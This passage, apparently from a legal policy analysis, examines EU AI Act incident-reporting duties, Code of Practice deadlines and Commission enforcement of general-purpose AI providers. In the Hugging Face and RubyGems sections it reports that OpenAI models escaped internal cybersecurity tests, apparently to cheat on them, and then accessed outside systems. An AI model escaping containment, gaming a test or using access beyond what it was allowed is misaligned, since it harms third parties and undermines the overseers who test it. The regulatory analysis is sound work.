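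An automated filter would help a lot. Suppose it catches every failure but also flags one harmless request in 10,000. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day along with the 100 real ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Staff who read 100 flagged requests a day would find about one failure among them, which is enough to discover the flaw but not to stop each instance of it.

The developer also sees only what passes between the product and the model. It may see the laboratory assistant look up a supplier's prices without learning whether the order went through or what the customer did with the chemicals. Contracts and privacy law may limit how long the developer can keep the requests.

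Once people can download the weights, the developer loses even this view, because copies running on other people's machines send it no data. The developer can still search forums and software repositories, collect complaints and support outside research. More people can study an open model, and some may find flaws the developer missed. But they will not see how people use the model privately either, so the developer will often hear of misuse only after it has caused visible harm.

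### Reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention systemic risk, so the propagation clause does not limit the duty to report, and a single death resulting from one product is reportable even if the harm could not spread.

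Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues turn this into deadlines in Measure 9.3, which run from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights.

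A signatory must report harm if its model's involvement led to it "directly or indirectly", or if it suspects this with reasonable likelihood. It therefore cannot wait for proof, or stay silent because a customer's software came between the model and the victim. The duty applies even if no one could have foreseen the harm. The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The reporting duty could cover risks that a signatory left out of its assessment. In the hiring example, the developer might have decided that bias was not a systemic risk. If it later learned that its model had led employers to break discrimination law, it would still have to report this within 15 days. It could combine similar cases in one report.

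By July 2025, when the Code appeared, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### From a poisoning to the AI Office

Suppose the customer in the chemistry example uses the laboratory assistant to make a poison, and someone dies on 1 March. On 20 March, the police find the conversation and contact the chemicals supplier, which tells the software company. The software company emails the model's developer on 8 April. If the developer has signed the Code and first learned of the case from that email, its initial report is due on 18 April, 48 days after the death.

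The Act does not guarantee that the email will be sent. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes as an early warning system for the authorities. But a laboratory assistant is probably not high-risk. Even a maker of hiring software, which is high-risk, would report to a national authority and not to the model's developer. The Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. For now, the developer depends on its contracts, its reporting channels and the news to learn of incidents.

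The developer's first report must cover the dates, the victim, the model, the chain of events as far as the developer knows it, and the developer's response. The root cause analysis can follow later. If the developer hosted the model, it may still have the customer's questions and the model's answers, while the software company has the record of the order. If the assistant ran on downloaded weights, the developer may have nothing to add to the police report. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

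The AI Office can then compare reports about different companies' models, which no developer can do. If it warned other signatories about assistants that order chemicals, none of them could plausibly call that type of product unforeseeable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan points out that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

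The definition of systemic risk matters for some of these powers. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk at Union level. Arguing that the risk cannot spread across the value chain, and so is not systemic, would not necessarily protect the provider. Article 93 also lets the Commission require compliance with the provider's other duties, or restrict or withdraw the model.

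Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build on a model, the right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has infringed the Act, and the AI Office has opened a channel for these complaints. If the developer withheld information about its model's limitations, the software company could complain and attach its own test results. The chemicals supplier does not build AI systems, so it would have to use the separate tool for public complaints. Whistleblowers can use a confidential tool. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that handles evaluations had only 36 staff in July. That may limit how many complaints it can pursue.

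Mätzler reports that the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55 in its first formal requests for information, in August. According to Soares, the requests focused on how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked about copyright.

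The question about monitoring concerns downstream risk, since most use of a released model happens in other companies' products. But the Commission does not appear to have published the questions, and none of these reports mentions a question about particular integrations, fine-tuned versions or agent pipelines. The requests therefore show that the AI Office expects providers to watch what happens after release, but not how far down the value chain they must look.

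### The Hugging Face case

The first incident to test these powers was the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models. The models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, apparently to cheat on it, and no customer's product was involved. Faisal reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

It is uncertain whether such harm fits the propagation clause, because it reached an outsider without passing through a product or a customer. The Commission would likely answer that the same ability could later pass into other companies' products. The breach supports that answer because it is evidence that the models could attack real systems.

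The impact might also have spread through Hugging Face. Many developers download models and data from it, so an agent that tampered with those files could have harmed products built by companies with no connection to OpenAI. The clause does not specify that every link in "the value chain" must use the model that created the risk, so it could be read to cover such harm. This reading is possible but strained, because the rest of the definition concerns risks from general-purpose AI models, not everything that might follow from a break-in. Faisal's account also mentions stolen code but no tampering with hosted models.

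The argument about the clause may hardly matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have signed the Code, which requires them to assess cyberattacks and loss of control in any case. A provider that had not signed would have more reason to raise the argument.

The exemption for testing before release in Article 2(8) is a stronger defence. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the tests. According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for tests deliberately run outside a laboratory, so it fits an escape poorly.

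The exemption would also protect a model less if it was already on sale. Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and what Faisal calls an unreleased test model, which suggests that the first two had been released. If so, Anthropic already had to assess and mitigate their risks, wherever the tests took place.

### Which incidents providers must report

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) expresses doubt that the Act required a report.

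Both views are possible under the definition of a serious incident, which lists types of harm but not cybersecurity breaches as such. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach, but under its glossary the Act's definitions take precedence. A breach that exposed personal data or seriously damaged property would probably count as a serious incident. If an agent escaped and accessed another company's server without causing any of the listed harms, the incident might not be reportable, although it would be an important warning.

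That gap may already have mattered in May 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported the incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

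Even if the RubyGems incident was too minor to report, it could have required an update to OpenAI's Model Report, because Measure 7.6 covers near misses. An update in May might have led OpenAI to strengthen its test environments before July. But in September Euractiv described the incident as recently discovered, so OpenAI may not have known about it in time.

### Towards the first formal cases

According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its October requests for information after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had affected organisations based in the EU. The answer could help show whether the harm reached the Union market.

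Stanciuc also cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and that these could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Timing would also complicate a fine. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August, when its power to fine began. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued after that date.

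Fines might also do little to prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted by Soares, points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict models' access to the internet until the provider has fixed the safety problem. If other companies use the model, this would also disable many harmless products, so the AI Office would need to know which integrations depend on that access.

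Bot Mutiny also lists a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, but no court appears to have ruled on what Article 55 requires in such a case. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. A company harmed by an escaped agent has to rely on other grounds, such as national negligence law, and a court might then have to decide what the developer should have foreseen.
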